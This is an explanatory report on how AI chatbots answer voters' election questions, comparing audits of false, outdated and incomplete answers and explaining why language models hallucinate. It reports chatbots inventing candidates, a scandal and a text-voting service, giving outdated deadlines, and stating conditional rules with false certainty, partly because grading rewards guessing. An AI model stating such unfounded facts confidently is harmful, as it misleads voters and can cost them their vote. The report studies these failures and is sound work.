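# False and Unsupported AI Answers About Elections, and Whether Official Sources, Citation Checks and Warnings Reduce Them

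## What can go wrong when a voter asks a chatbot about an election?

A chatbot is a generative AI product that answers questions in prose, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot. The term also covers the AI summaries that Google places above its search results. Voters ask chatbots how to register, when the deadlines are, what identification to bring, who is standing and what the parties propose. Some answers are false. Others describe the rules of an earlier election, leave out something the voter needed, or link to pages that do not support them.

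A false answer is usually called a hallucination, which means a fluent statement by a language model that is false or unsupported by its sources. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* (2024), a factsheet on that year's UK general election, defines the term slightly more broadly, to include misleading information.

### From the question to the answer

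Suppose that a voter in Nevada asks a chatbot, two weeks before election day, "Can I still register, and where?"

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on a huge quantity of text, much of it from the internet, to continue a passage with plausible words. The text stops at a date called the model's knowledge cutoff. If Nevada's legislature moves a deadline after that date, the trained model does not reflect the change.

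Many chatbots can also search the web. The software determines for each question whether to search, and if it does, it gives the model text from the pages it finds along with the voter's question. An answer written after a search can include a rule change from last week, but it can also repeat errors or outdated information from those pages. Without a search, the answer is based only on the model's training, though it may read exactly the same.

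*Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a research summary from the AI Security Institute, the UK government's AI testing body, contrasts a search engine's list of varied sources with a chatbot's single fluent answer. The answer often includes links the voter can check, but a chatbot can state a deadline and link to a page that doesn't mention it.

*We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) describes other software around the model: filters that screen questions and replies, standing instructions from the company, and memory features that carry details about a user from one conversation to the next. The model's output also varies at random. Two neighbours in Reno who ask whether they can still register to vote can therefore get different answers, and either may get a new one the following week. If the user was not logged in, the answer disappears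 afterwards and researchers cannot reconstruct it.

In January 2024, a group of AI experts and election officials from both parties tested five chatbots on questions about voting. Fortune (2024) reported that four of them wrongly said Nevada voters could not register in the last weeks before election day, although the state has allowed same-day registration since 2019. Nevada's secretary of state, Francisco Aguilar, took part in the tests and said the wrong information "scared" him. A knowledge cutoff is a poor explanation for the error, because the law was more than four years old by then. The error could have come from old pages about Nevada or from pages about the many states that close registration weeks before election day.

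### Five kinds of fault

It helps to keep five faults apart, because a remedy for one can leave another untouched.

- Invented fact: the answer contains a person, event or rule that never existed. The British think tank Demos tested five services during the 2026 Scottish campaign and got a non-existent candidate and a made-up expenses scandal, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services*.
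- Outdated rule: the answer gives the rules or dates of an earlier election as current, for example a registration cutoff that Nevada has since abolished.
- Incomplete answer: every statement is true, but something the voter needs in order to vote is missing. A chatbot might describe the registration procedure correctly and never mention the website where the voter has to complete it.
- Source that does not support the statement: a source supports a statement if a reader of the source alone would conclude that the statement is true. An answer that gives a registration deadline and links to a county page about polling hours fails this test, even if the deadline is right.
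- False certainty about a conditional rule: the answer turns "it depends" into yes or no. "You must show photo ID at the polling station" is true for a voter in Glasgow at a UK general election and false for the same voter at a Scottish Parliament election.

A single answer can combine several of these errors. Most of them count as hallucinations under the definition above. For example, an obsolete deadline given as current is false, whatever its origin. An incomplete answer does not count as a hallucination, so an evaluator who looks only for false statements will pass it. The American nonprofit States United tested ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries early in 2026. Its *AI and Elections* (2026) reports that many of the lists of candidates for governor named only real candidates but left others out.

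Journalists at BBC Wales had a similar experience with six chatbots before the Welsh Parliament election that May. Summer, in *AI chatbots giving misleading voting advice in run-up to election*, describes many candidate lists that were correct but incomplete. One list from Gemini, of people who might "usually" stand in a constituency, included a former member who had died in 2025. The error rate depends heavily on which of these faults an evaluator counts.

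### Why elections are a hard case

A chatbot can mislead a voter by giving a fact, such as a registration deadline, that is correct only for another state or an earlier election. The United States has fifty sets of state rules and thousands of local jurisdictions. States United points out that deadlines, postal voting procedures, polling places and candidates vary by state, county or precinct and change with every election cycle.

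A chatbot can't answer some questions without private information. To name the nearest polling place, it would need the voter's address and the current precinct map, so in practice it has to send the voter to the official lookup tool. Candidate lists are difficult because they can change quickly. When States United was running its tests, Arizona's 2026 race for governor had at least nine declared candidates, and filing was still open. A system that fetches web pages only occasionally will fall behind such changes.

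Models have little text to learn from about small contests. These contests attract less press coverage, and their candidates often publish thinner platforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot voting advice could help and harm voters. Let's regulate accordingly*. The article cites a Dutch study of the March 2026 municipal elections, which found that chatbots recommended local parties significantly less often than national ones.

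Voters who ask a chatbot for advice only days before an election have little time to check its answers. Many Dutch voters wait that long to use voting aids, questionnaires that match a person's views with the parties' positions, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025). Chris Johnson, a Georgia voter who asked ChatGPT to find the most libertarian candidate in the state's primary, told the New York Times that it felt easier than the old way, "but I am not sure that everything was correct." The article, which The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *'Who should I vote for?'* (2026), also reports experts' worry that chatbots' confident prose discourages people from checking.

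A Nevadan who stays home because a chatbot wrongly said they couldn't register loses their vote in that election, and a correction after election day can't restore it. In states without same-day registration, a correction about registering has to come even earlier, before the registration deadline.

However, in randomised trials by the AI Security Institute, 2,858 people in the UK researched political topics with either a chatbot or a search engine, and both groups became better informed by almost exactly the same amount. This is a good reason to doubt that chatbots generally make voters ignorant. But the topics were immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines, and the researchers measured belief in true and false claims on a seven-point scale, where small gains and losses average out. The trials did not test deadlines, and a person who has the wrong deadline is not helped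 by small gains elsewhere.

### How many voters ask

Deliberate use is still modest, at least in the United States, where the Pew Research Center has asked about general and electoral use separately. Its June report, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that about half of American adults use chatbots, about four in ten use them to search for information, and six in ten read AI summaries in search results. None of these figures is specific to elections.

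In October, Pew asked U.S. adults whether they were using chatbots to find information about the 2026 elections, and 8% said they were (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Of this group, 76% wanted candidates' positions on issues, 71% wanted to check something they had heard or read, and 40% wanted information about registration, polling places or voting by mail, according to the local news site Fingerlakes1.com (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). Forty percent of 8% is about 3%, so roughly one American adult in thirty had asked a chatbot a question like the Nevada voter's. The breakdown comes from 427 respondents, with a margin of error of plus or minus 5.7 percentage points.

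The 8% figure probably understates how many people read AI-written election information. Someone who types "voter registration deadline" into Google and reads the summary at the top may not think of that as using a chatbot. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) discusses a poll in which 62% said they would rely on Google Search to learn about candidates, though nobody knows what share of those searches brings up a summary. Questions about intentions produce much larger numbers than questions about behaviour. Metaxa and Engler cite a February 2026 poll in which 39% of American voters said they were very or somewhat likely to use chatbots to learn about candidates or elections.

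British figures are higher. The AI Security Institute surveyed 2,499 adults around the 2024 general election. Of those who used chatbots, 32%, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had used one to find information directly relevant to their vote. Two years later, Demos put the share at 20% of adults, Local Government Lawyer reports. That figure comes from a survey of 2,005 people that the polling firm Opinium conducted in the week before the May 2026 elections and describes in *AI, elections and online misinformation*. Some of the increase may be real, but the Demos figure also includes AI search services, covers all adults rather than eligible voters, and concerns local and devolved elections.

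A third survey shows how much the results depend on the question's wording. In the week before the same May elections, researchers at the University of Strathclyde, working with the pollster Survation, asked people in Scotland how often they used chatbots for election-related purposes. Luxton, Frelin and colleagues report in *From chatbots to the ballotbox* that 71% never did, which leaves up to 29% who did at least sometimes, well above the Demos figure. Yet only about one in ten had researched parties' policies, looked up candidates or leaders, or checked a political claim, and 7% had used a chatbot to help decide their vote. Age matters more than wording. A quarter of those aged 25 to 34 used AI tools often or very often for information about the election, while nearly 90% of those over 65 never used chatbots for it.

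### Official sources and the proposed remedies

An official source is information from the body legally responsible for running the election. In the United States, that means secretaries of state or other chief election officials, and county and municipal clerks. They maintain the registration databases, administer postal voting and certify results.

States United argues for using election offices' websites because no other kind of source has the same legal responsibility for being right about the voter's own jurisdiction. The office that publishes a registration deadline also administers it, so a change appears there first. A newspaper or a Wikipedia article may give the correct date, and a voter-information charity may explain it more clearly, but the clerk who receives a late form will go by the office's date. Official sites can still contain mistakes or lag behind a court ruling, and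 States United concedes that their quality varies from state to state.

An office is also authoritative only on matters within its duties. A county clerk can settle where a resident of that county votes, but has no special authority on a neighbouring county's polling places or a party's tax plans. The closest thing to an authority on the tax plans is the party's manifesto, which is a primary source but not an official one. This limit matters because candidates' positions were the most common subject in Pew's October survey, well ahead of registration and polling places.

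The three most discussed remedies are grounding, citation checking, and warnings and referrals. The European Commission recommends all three in its 2024 election guidelines for very large online platforms and search engines. Grounding means giving the model documents or data, in this case official electoral information, and making it answer from them instead of from its training data. Citation checking means comparing an answer's quotations and references with the cited source, to see whether the quoted words appear there and whether the source supports the statement. Warnings and referrals leave the answer unchanged, but alert the user that it may be wrong and point to the election authority through a link, a banner or a sentence in the text.

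## How often do chatbots get election questions wrong?

Audits of chatbots' answers about elections have reported failure rates from 0% to 90%. These audits put a fixed set of questions to deployed systems and grade the answers against a reference. Most of the spread comes from the auditors' choices, especially which questions they asked and what they counted as a failure. Results from the 2026 audits vary less on questions about voting procedure. On average across the products each audit tested, the share of answers containing a false or outdated statement ranged from zero to about one in seven, and answers in Spanish were worse. Many more answers left out something a voter needed.

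### Half the answers wrong in early 2024

The AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the newsroom Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study, ran the January 2024 test in which models got Nevada's registration rule wrong. According to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024), more than 40 election officials and AI experts took part. They asked five models (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini, Llama 2 and Mixtral) 26 questions that a voter might ask. Teams of raters voted on each of the 130 answers, relying on the officials' experience and on web searches. Majorities of raters judged 51% of the answers inaccurate, 40% harmful and 38% incomplete, and an answer could fall into all three groups. The inaccurate share rises to 63% if it includes every answer that at least one rater judged inaccurate.

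Chatbots made up some answers. *AI doesn't have all the answers* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reports that Llama 2 said Californians could vote by text message, which nobody in the United States can do, and invented a service called "Vote by Text". Gemini told a voter in zip code 19121, a mostly Black neighbourhood of Philadelphia, that no voting precinct with that code existed.

GPT-4 clearly did best of the five models. The raters found nearly half of Claude's answers inaccurate, and more than 60% of the answers from each of the other three. Only one question got answers from all five models that every rater accepted. In that question, a user who worried that the 2020 election had been stolen asked for evidence to share with people who disagreed.

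The companies objected because the testers had reached the models through developer interfaces (APIs), which other firms use to build products, rather than through the chatbots that the public uses. A Meta spokesperson said this made the analysis "meaningless", and that when Meta put the same questions to its consumer chatbot, most of the answers directed users to information from state election authorities. The testers replied that voters may unknowingly use these models inside other companies' apps. Both points are reasonable, and the 51% figure applies only to models tested through APIs in early 2024 on a small set of questions.

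### Voting procedure in 2026

States United found the lowest error rate. In September and October 2025, it asked ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries how to register to vote in six states and when the primary and general elections were. It found verifiable factual errors in 8.2% of 281 ChatGPT answers and 6.9% of 216 Google answers. In January and February 2026, it asked a broader set of questions in Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania, adding postal voting, polling places, candidates and vote counting, and found no factual errors in 402 responses.

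However, many of those 402 responses contained no statements to check, because partway through the second round Google began answering many election questions with only a list of links. These responses are not evidence of accuracy. States United doesn't report how many there were, but its percentages are consistent with 161, which would leave 160 answers from ChatGPT and 81 written summaries from Google.

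Zero errors in 241 answers is still compatible with an error rate above zero. If the true rate is *p* and the answers are independent of one another, the chance of seeing no errors at all is (1 − *p*)^241. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably open:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/241) ≈ 1.2%

The same formula gives 0.7% when all 402 responses are counted, so including the link lists makes the result look stronger than it is. The bound is 1.9% for ChatGPT's 160 answers alone and 3.6% for Google's 81 summaries.

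The answers weren't independent, because the researchers asked roughly thirty distinct questions repeatedly. If a chatbot gets a given question either right every time or wrong every time, the sample is effectively thirty questions, and the bound rises to nearly 10%. The right bound is probably somewhere between that figure and the one that assumes independence. The improvement since the first round may well be real, but the questions and states also changed, so it is hard to say how much came from better chatbots.

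The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, ran a harder test. Its report, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), covers 2,400 answers given in June 2026 by six models with web search turned on: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. For each of ten states, the researchers wrote 15 ordinary voter questions and five loaded ones, such as whether mail-in ballots are used for fraud. They asked each model every question once in English and once in Spanish.

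Before grading the ordinary questions, the researchers wrote a full answer to each from official sources, including deadlines, exceptions and expected changes in the law. An AI model flagged possible faults, and seven analysts then gave each answer one of four grades, or recorded that the model had declined to respond:

- accurate, specific and clear;
- correct at its core, but vague or incomplete in a way that could cause a voter to fail;
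- outdated;
- false for some other reason.

In English, 71% of the 900 answers received the top grade. Another 16% were vague or incomplete, 6% were outdated and 6% were otherwise false. Two answers from Muse Spark gave Election Day as 4 November, one day after the correct date.

A third audit produced a similar figure with quite different questions. The American group Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to track seven products through the campaign, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Perplexity and Google's AI summaries. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) covers 151,872 answers about 63 close races for the House, the Senate and governorships. The researchers copied their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so they use the wording people actually type.

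In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. That is close to the 12% of English answers that the ISD analysts graded outdated or false. Gardner also reports that 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. She doesn't give the size of the October sample, and readers can't work out how precise the 13.9% is from the total of 151,872 answers.

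Error rates also differed widely between products. About a third of Claude's answers on voting were outdated or false, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If all seven products supplied equal numbers of answers, the other four had an average error rate of about 7%.

### Can the audits rank the models?

De la Fuente and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89.3% of the ordinary questions in English. Gemini did so for 84%, Grok for 66%, Claude Sonnet for 64%, DeepSeek for 63% and Muse Spark for 61%.

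Each score rests on 150 answers, so GPT-5.5's 89.3% means 134 good ones. The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion *p* from *n* answers is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here that is

1.96 × √(0.893 × 0.107 / 150) ≈ 0.049,

or about five percentage points, which gives a range from 84% to 94%. Gemini's score sits at the bottom edge of that range. The margin on the difference between the two models is larger, close to eight points, because both scores are uncertain. A lead of five points is therefore too small to show that GPT-5.5 is better. Its lead of 23 points over Grok is far outside chance, and so is Gemini's lead of 18. The four lower models are too close together to rank.

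This calculation treats the 150 questions as a random sample from a large pool of similar ones. Asking GPT-5.5 the same questions again would probably change its score by less than five points, because a model gets many questions right, or wrong, nearly every time. The margin doesn't cover grading errors or differences between these states and others.

Asking a chatbot each question once gives a fair estimate of its average accuracy but doesn't show which answers are reliable. If it gives the right deadline nine times out of ten, a single test will usually miss the error, but one in ten voters who ask will get the wrong date.

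The researchers noticed that GPT-5.5, the most expensive of the five models they reached through developer interfaces, also gave the most complete answers. Its answers cost 17.5 cents each on average, compared with 1.7 cents for DeepSeek's. They conclude that voters who don't pay for premium models are more likely to get poor guidance. That may be true, but the audit is weak evidence for it because it compared five companies' default free models and didn't compare any company's paid version with its free one.

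### Candidates, races and districts

Questions about who is running are harder for chatbots than questions about the election date, and the most common error is leaving out candidates. In States United's second round, ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about races for governor, 35.7% of those about attorney general and 28.6% of those about secretary of state. Google's written summaries were incomplete in 44.4% of answers about governor and 42.9% of those about each of the other two offices.

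The 88.9% comes from a small sample. It is consistent with 16 incomplete lists out of 18 (six lists for each of the three states), and with so few lists the true rate could be anywhere from about two thirds to nearly all. The rate also varied widely by state. Across both products, every list of candidates for governor of Arizona was incomplete, compared with 77.8% for Michigan and 44.4% for Pennsylvania. Filing in Arizona was still open, so the same test a few months later might have given a much lower figure.

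Thania Sanchez, who leads research at States United, told CyberScoop in *AI is getting better at election facts* that chatbots' answers tend to name the Republican and the Democrat and omit third-party candidates. A voter then assumes that only two people are running. This hides some of the choices on the ballot, though it doesn't stop anyone from voting.

The Washington Post asked six chatbots for complete voter guides, using addresses in every US county. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (2026), Schaul and Duncan describe more than 3,000 of these guides. ChatGPT added a Senate race that wasn't taking place in 2026 to a guide for a Missouri address, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office.

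In this analysis, the chatbots failed to say which congressional district the address was in 48% of the time, and when they did name a district, it was wrong 22% of the time. Out of every 100 guides, about 41 gave the right district, 11 gave a wrong one and 48 gave none. The 48% is the most quoted number from the analysis, and some of the coverage misread it. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, presents it as an error rate. A voter given no district can look it up elsewhere, but a voter given the wrong one may read about House candidates who aren't on their ballot.

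In Scotland, Demos found errors in 34% of the chatbot answers it collected, including a made-up expenses scandal and a candidate who didn't exist. The American audits of voting procedure would rarely catch such inventions because their questions seldom concern individual politicians.

Yet answers about candidates aren't always worse than answers about procedure. Gardner's question set covers policy platforms, candidates' backgrounds, controversies and likely winners as well as voting rules. Across the whole set, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error, and 10.9% contained either a clear error or a misleading claim. Both figures are below the 13.9% for voting logistics, although the grading standards may not be identical. The study covered only close races for major offices, and the heavy press coverage of such races probably made the questions about candidates easier.

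### The gap between English and Spanish

All six models in the ISD audit did worse in Spanish than in English. De la Fuente and colleagues graded 55% of the Spanish answers accurate and complete, 16 percentage points below the English figure. With 900 answers in each language, chance alone would explain a gap of only four or five points. GPT-5.5 fell the least, from 89% to 82%. DeepSeek fell to 40% and Muse Spark to 38%.

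About 64% of the decline came from vague or incomplete answers, which got the core fact right but left out a deadline, an exception or a fallback. The share of outdated or false answers also rose, from 12% to 18%.

One of the largest gaps between English and Spanish answers was on the plainest question in the set, whether the user could vote by mail in a given state. Only 42% of the Spanish answers were complete, 35 percentage points lower than in English. Muse Spark gave a complete answer only for Arizona. The Spanish answers were no shorter than the English ones, so length doesn't explain the gap. Literal translation caused some of the problems, for example by confusing polling places with county election offices.

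To check whether graders had been harsher on one language, the analysts took the 25 questions on which the grades differed most and reviewed all 300 English and Spanish answers again side by side.

Gardner reports that Dewey Digital, starting in September, asked the chatbots four questions in Spanish in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. On voting, 32% of the Spanish attempts ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. When the chatbots do answer in Spanish, their answers are also more likely to have gaps.

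The gap between English and Spanish answers nearly disappeared on the loaded questions. The models in the ISD audit rejected the false or misleading claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones, and endorsed it in 1% and 2%. An AI model graded the answers, and analysts checked 5% of its work. Gemini, which was among the best on procedural questions, gave an ambiguous reply to 18% of the loaded questions, and Muse Spark did so for 22% of those in English. The models did best on famous fraud claims, as in 2024, and less well on vaguer ones. Only Grok refuted the suggestion that undetected "ballot harvesting", the collection of other people's ballots, had influenced elections in North Carolina.

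### What counts as a failure

Forum AI found the highest failure rate after putting more than 3,100 questions on many news topics to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. More than half therefore failed without containing a factual error. Anchor Change's *voters are using ai to fact check*, a newsletter by one of Forum AI's experts, lists the flaws that counted as failures, including a clear partisan lean and a citation to an outlet controlled by a foreign state.

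The table sets the main results beside the fault that each one measures.

| Audit | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Proof News, 2024 | Most raters judged the answer inaccurate | 51% |
| States United, second round | A checkable claim was wrong | 0% |
| States United, ChatGPT on governor races | A declared candidate was missing | 88.9% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | Outdated or false | 12% |
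| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | Anything short of accurate and complete | 29% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, Spanish | Anything short of accurate and complete | 45% |
| Gardner, voting logistics | Outdated or wrong on a stated fact | 13.9% |
| Gardner, voting logistics | Could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| Schaul and Duncan | No congressional district named | 48% |
| Demos, Scotland | Contained errors | 34% |
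| Bloomberg Government on Forum AI | Contained a factual error | 36% |
| Bloomberg Government on Forum AI | Failed on accuracy, bias or sources | 90% |

Suppose a chatbot correctly tells the Nevada voter that they can register on election day, but doesn't mention that they need identification and cites a partisan blog. States United's accuracy test would pass this answer because the one claim in it is true. The ISD analysts would probably mark it incomplete, since the voter could arrive without the right document. Forum AI could fail it just for citing the blog. The same answer would then raise the failure rate in the ISD and Forum AI audits and lower it in States United's.

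Audits also differ in how they grade answers about conditional rules. The ISD analysts graded an answer as false if it presented a conditional outcome as automatic, such as by saying that officials will reject a ballot when they would check something else first. A grader who checks individual facts, such as dates and addresses, against an official website could easily miss this error.

Completeness is the hardest thing to grade consistently, because the result depends on how much the auditor includes in the reference answer. A reference answer that lists every exception will make almost any short reply look incomplete. The most useful measure for voters is probably whether following an answer could cause them to lose their vote. The audits differ in how strictly they judge this. De la Fuente and colleagues treat every outdated or false answer as potentially misleading, while in Gardner's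 sample the number of answers that could mislead a voter was less than half the number that contained a wrong or outdated fact.

### Questions, places and products

States United asked short, standard questions, such as when a state holds its general election. In the ISD audit, more than half of the ordinary questions concerned a particular state's unusual rules or recent changes, and the researchers consulted current and former election officials about them. The researchers chose the ten states partly because the law there had changed recently or was in dispute. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that their results describe these higher-risk settings and shouldn't be treated as a national average.

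Even among those ten states, the share of outdated or false answers ranged from 7% for Georgia to 28% for Ohio. States also rank differently depending on the measure. Pennsylvania had the highest share of fully accurate answers, but 16% of its answers were outdated or false, more than twice Georgia's rate.

The wording of a question also affects the answer. Utah asks postal voters to write four identification digits on their ballot envelope, but officials can still accept a ballot without them by checking the signature. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Only four of the 36 answers to three broader questions about postal voting explained it. A voter who doesn't already know about the digits will ask the broad question, so an audit made up of precise questions will tend to overstate how well chatbots perform.

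It isn't clear how closely any of these question sets matches what voters ask. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day were about elections or voting. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood on an issue. People asking about judicial races and ballot measures were much more likely to want help deciding. Neither States United nor the ISD researchers tested questions about judges or ballot measures. Candidates' positions also came first in Pew's October survey. The best-documented error rates therefore cover a minority of what people ask, though mistakes on those questions can most directly cause someone to lose their vote.

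The objection that Meta raised in 2024 also applies to some of the newer work. De la Fuente and colleagues reached five of their six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the standing instructions, filters and election safeguards of the public apps. They tested the sixth, Muse Spark, by hand in Meta's own chatbot, and they caution that its results aren't directly comparable with the rest. Neither they nor the 2024 testers put the same questions to a model through both its developer interface and its public app, so the size of the difference is unknown. States United avoided this problem by testing the public products, using ChatGPT without logging in, but Google changed its product in the middle of the study.

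Any of these figures can also go out of date within months. On 20 October, OpenAI updated *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) to announce that ChatGPT now draws on voting information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles it with state and local officials. The ISD audit took place in June, so its GPT-5.5 scores can't reflect that change. Schaul and Duncan found significant errors in their voter guides despite such partnerships at both OpenAI and Anthropic. But the Post published their analysis only four days after OpenAI's update, so some or all of the guides may predate the update.

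## Why do models state false election facts?

False election answers have several causes. Some facts appear too rarely in training text for a model to learn them, and developers usually grade models in a way that rewards guessing over saying "I don't know". Some answers repeat a rule that has since changed, or omit the conditions attached to it. Answers to the same question also vary from day to day. Retrieval, in which software fetches relevant pages and gives them to the model with the question, can remove some of these causes but not all.

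### Facts too rare to learn

Language models learn to continue text during pretraining, the first stage of their training. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that this stage would produce false statements even if every statement in the training text were true. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

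Larger models make almost no spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns, but many election facts are as arbitrary as birthdays. Nobody can work out the address of a polling place from the addresses in the next county. If the right address appears on only one page of the training text, a model has little basis for producing it rather than another plausible address.

Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing two tasks: producing true answers, and sorting true answers from plausible false ones. Leaving out some correction terms, they prove that

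error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate

The misclassification rate measures how often the model's own probabilities mislabel statements drawn from an equal mix of true and false ones. When facts follow no pattern, this sorting is close to random guessing, so the misclassification rate approaches one half and the lower bound on the error rate approaches 100%.

The training text contains some local facts, so the researchers also estimate how many are missing. They use an idea of Alan Turing's: the chance that the next item sampled will be new is roughly the share of the sample that consists of items seen exactly once. Suppose the training text contains ten million statements of local election facts, and two million of them state a fact that appears only once. Then about 20% of further questions of this kind will concern facts that the text never mentioned. A model fresh from pretraining will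 answer at least roughly 20% of all such questions falsely, because text of this kind normally gives a specific answer. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) contains an earlier version of this result, which didn't allow for "I don't know" as an answer.

The estimate works best when a question has many plausible wrong answers, so it fits polling-place addresses and candidates' names better than yes-or-no questions, such as whether a state allows registration on election day. It also can't explain errors about facts that thousands of pages repeat, such as the date of a general election, which Muse Spark got wrong by a day.

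*The 2026 midterms* (Finn, Bell and colleagues, 2025), a study of American political questions, is consistent with the theory but doesn't test it. It found that chatbots' answers tended to drift towards the national level, and that chatbots could invent answers to questions that needed nuance.

A finished product can still avoid false answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and reply "I don't know" to everything else. They think chatbots often answer even when unsure because of the next stage of training.

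### Why guessing pays

After pretraining, developers adjust the model to make its answers more useful and accurate, and they measure progress with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Even guessing a birthday, with a one-in-365 chance of being right, therefore scores better on average than saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit.

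They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point, and "I don't know" still earns zero. The expected score for answering becomes

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering pays only when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold. With *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which is a slip, since a penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds.)

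| Chance that the answer is right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of giving the right registration deadline for a small county. Under ordinary grading, it scores better on average by stating the date, but under the 3-point penalty it scores better by referring the voter to the county clerk. An even higher threshold would probably serve the voter better, because a wrong deadline can keep them from voting, while a referral only requires a phone call. At *t* = 0.9, the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 points.

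How answers are graded can reverse the ranking of real models. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a companion article to the paper, compares two older OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. Ordinary grading, which counts only correct answers, puts o4-mini slightly ahead. If each wrong answer instead lost 3 points, o4-mini would score −201 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −56, both below the 0 that a program would score by declining every question.

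The mathematics is simple and hard to dispute, but it is uncertain how strongly benchmark scores shape the chatbots that voters use. The comparison shows that a developer can release a model that declines to answer far more often, with a small loss of accuracy.

The models in the election audit by de la Fuente and colleagues almost never refused to answer. For ordinary questions in English, the accurate and faulty answers add up to 100%, so refusals were at most about 1% after rounding. The models could search the web, so they may have had good grounds for most of those answers. But the researchers report that the models repeatedly gave definite answers to questions whose correct answers were conditional or had recently changed.

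Changing the grading would also help only if a model's confidence matched its accuracy. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same argument against right-or-wrong grading, but adds that models systematically overestimate their chance of being correct. A model that is 90% confident in an answer with a 60% chance of being correct will still give it under the stricter rule.

### Old rules in training text and on the web

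For one question each in Arizona, Minnesota, Ohio and Pennsylvania, more than half of the 12 answers that de la Fuente and colleagues collected were outdated or false. Outside Ohio, the faulty answers often gave a rule that lawmakers or judges had replaced.

The Arizona question concerned postal ballots whose signature doesn't match the voter's registration record. Voters can "cure" such a ballot by confirming their signature after the election. Under the old rule, they had five business days if a federal office was on the ballot and three otherwise, according to an Arizona State Senate fact sheet. A 2024 act shortened the longer period to five calendar days, according to a summary by the Arizona Legislature (2024). *Emergency Election Procedures Enacted for 2024 Arizona Elections*, a guide by the law firm Snell & Wilmer, says this change applies to federal elections in 2024, 2025 and 2026.

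Every model except Gemini said voters had five business days to contact the county, when they had five calendar days. Seven of the 12 answers were outdated or false. After the election on Tuesday 3 November 2026, five calendar days ended on Sunday 8 November, while five business days would have ended on Tuesday 10 November. A voter who relied on the wrong deadline and contacted the county on Monday would have been a day late.

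Old web pages can perpetuate this error. In the fact-check *Are voters allowed to fix ballot signature discrepancies after Election Day*, Gerard writes that voters have five business days to fix a discrepancy and cites the legislature's own page on the subject. That page may contribute to the error. In a court brief, Arizona state legislators (2024) cite the new deadline as a session law, part of the collected acts of a particular year. Because the act overrides the permanent code only temporarily, the code may still show the old period. A chatbot could then give the wrong deadline even if it quotes an official page word for word.

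The deadline is also due to change again. Votebeat (2026), a news site that covers election administration, reported in February on a bill that would restore the deadline of five business days starting in 2027. A later summary by the Arizona House of Representatives describes a period of seven calendar days for general elections with a federal office on the ballot. For a Tuesday election, both periods end on the following Tuesday, so an answer that was outdated in 2026 could give the right day in 2028.

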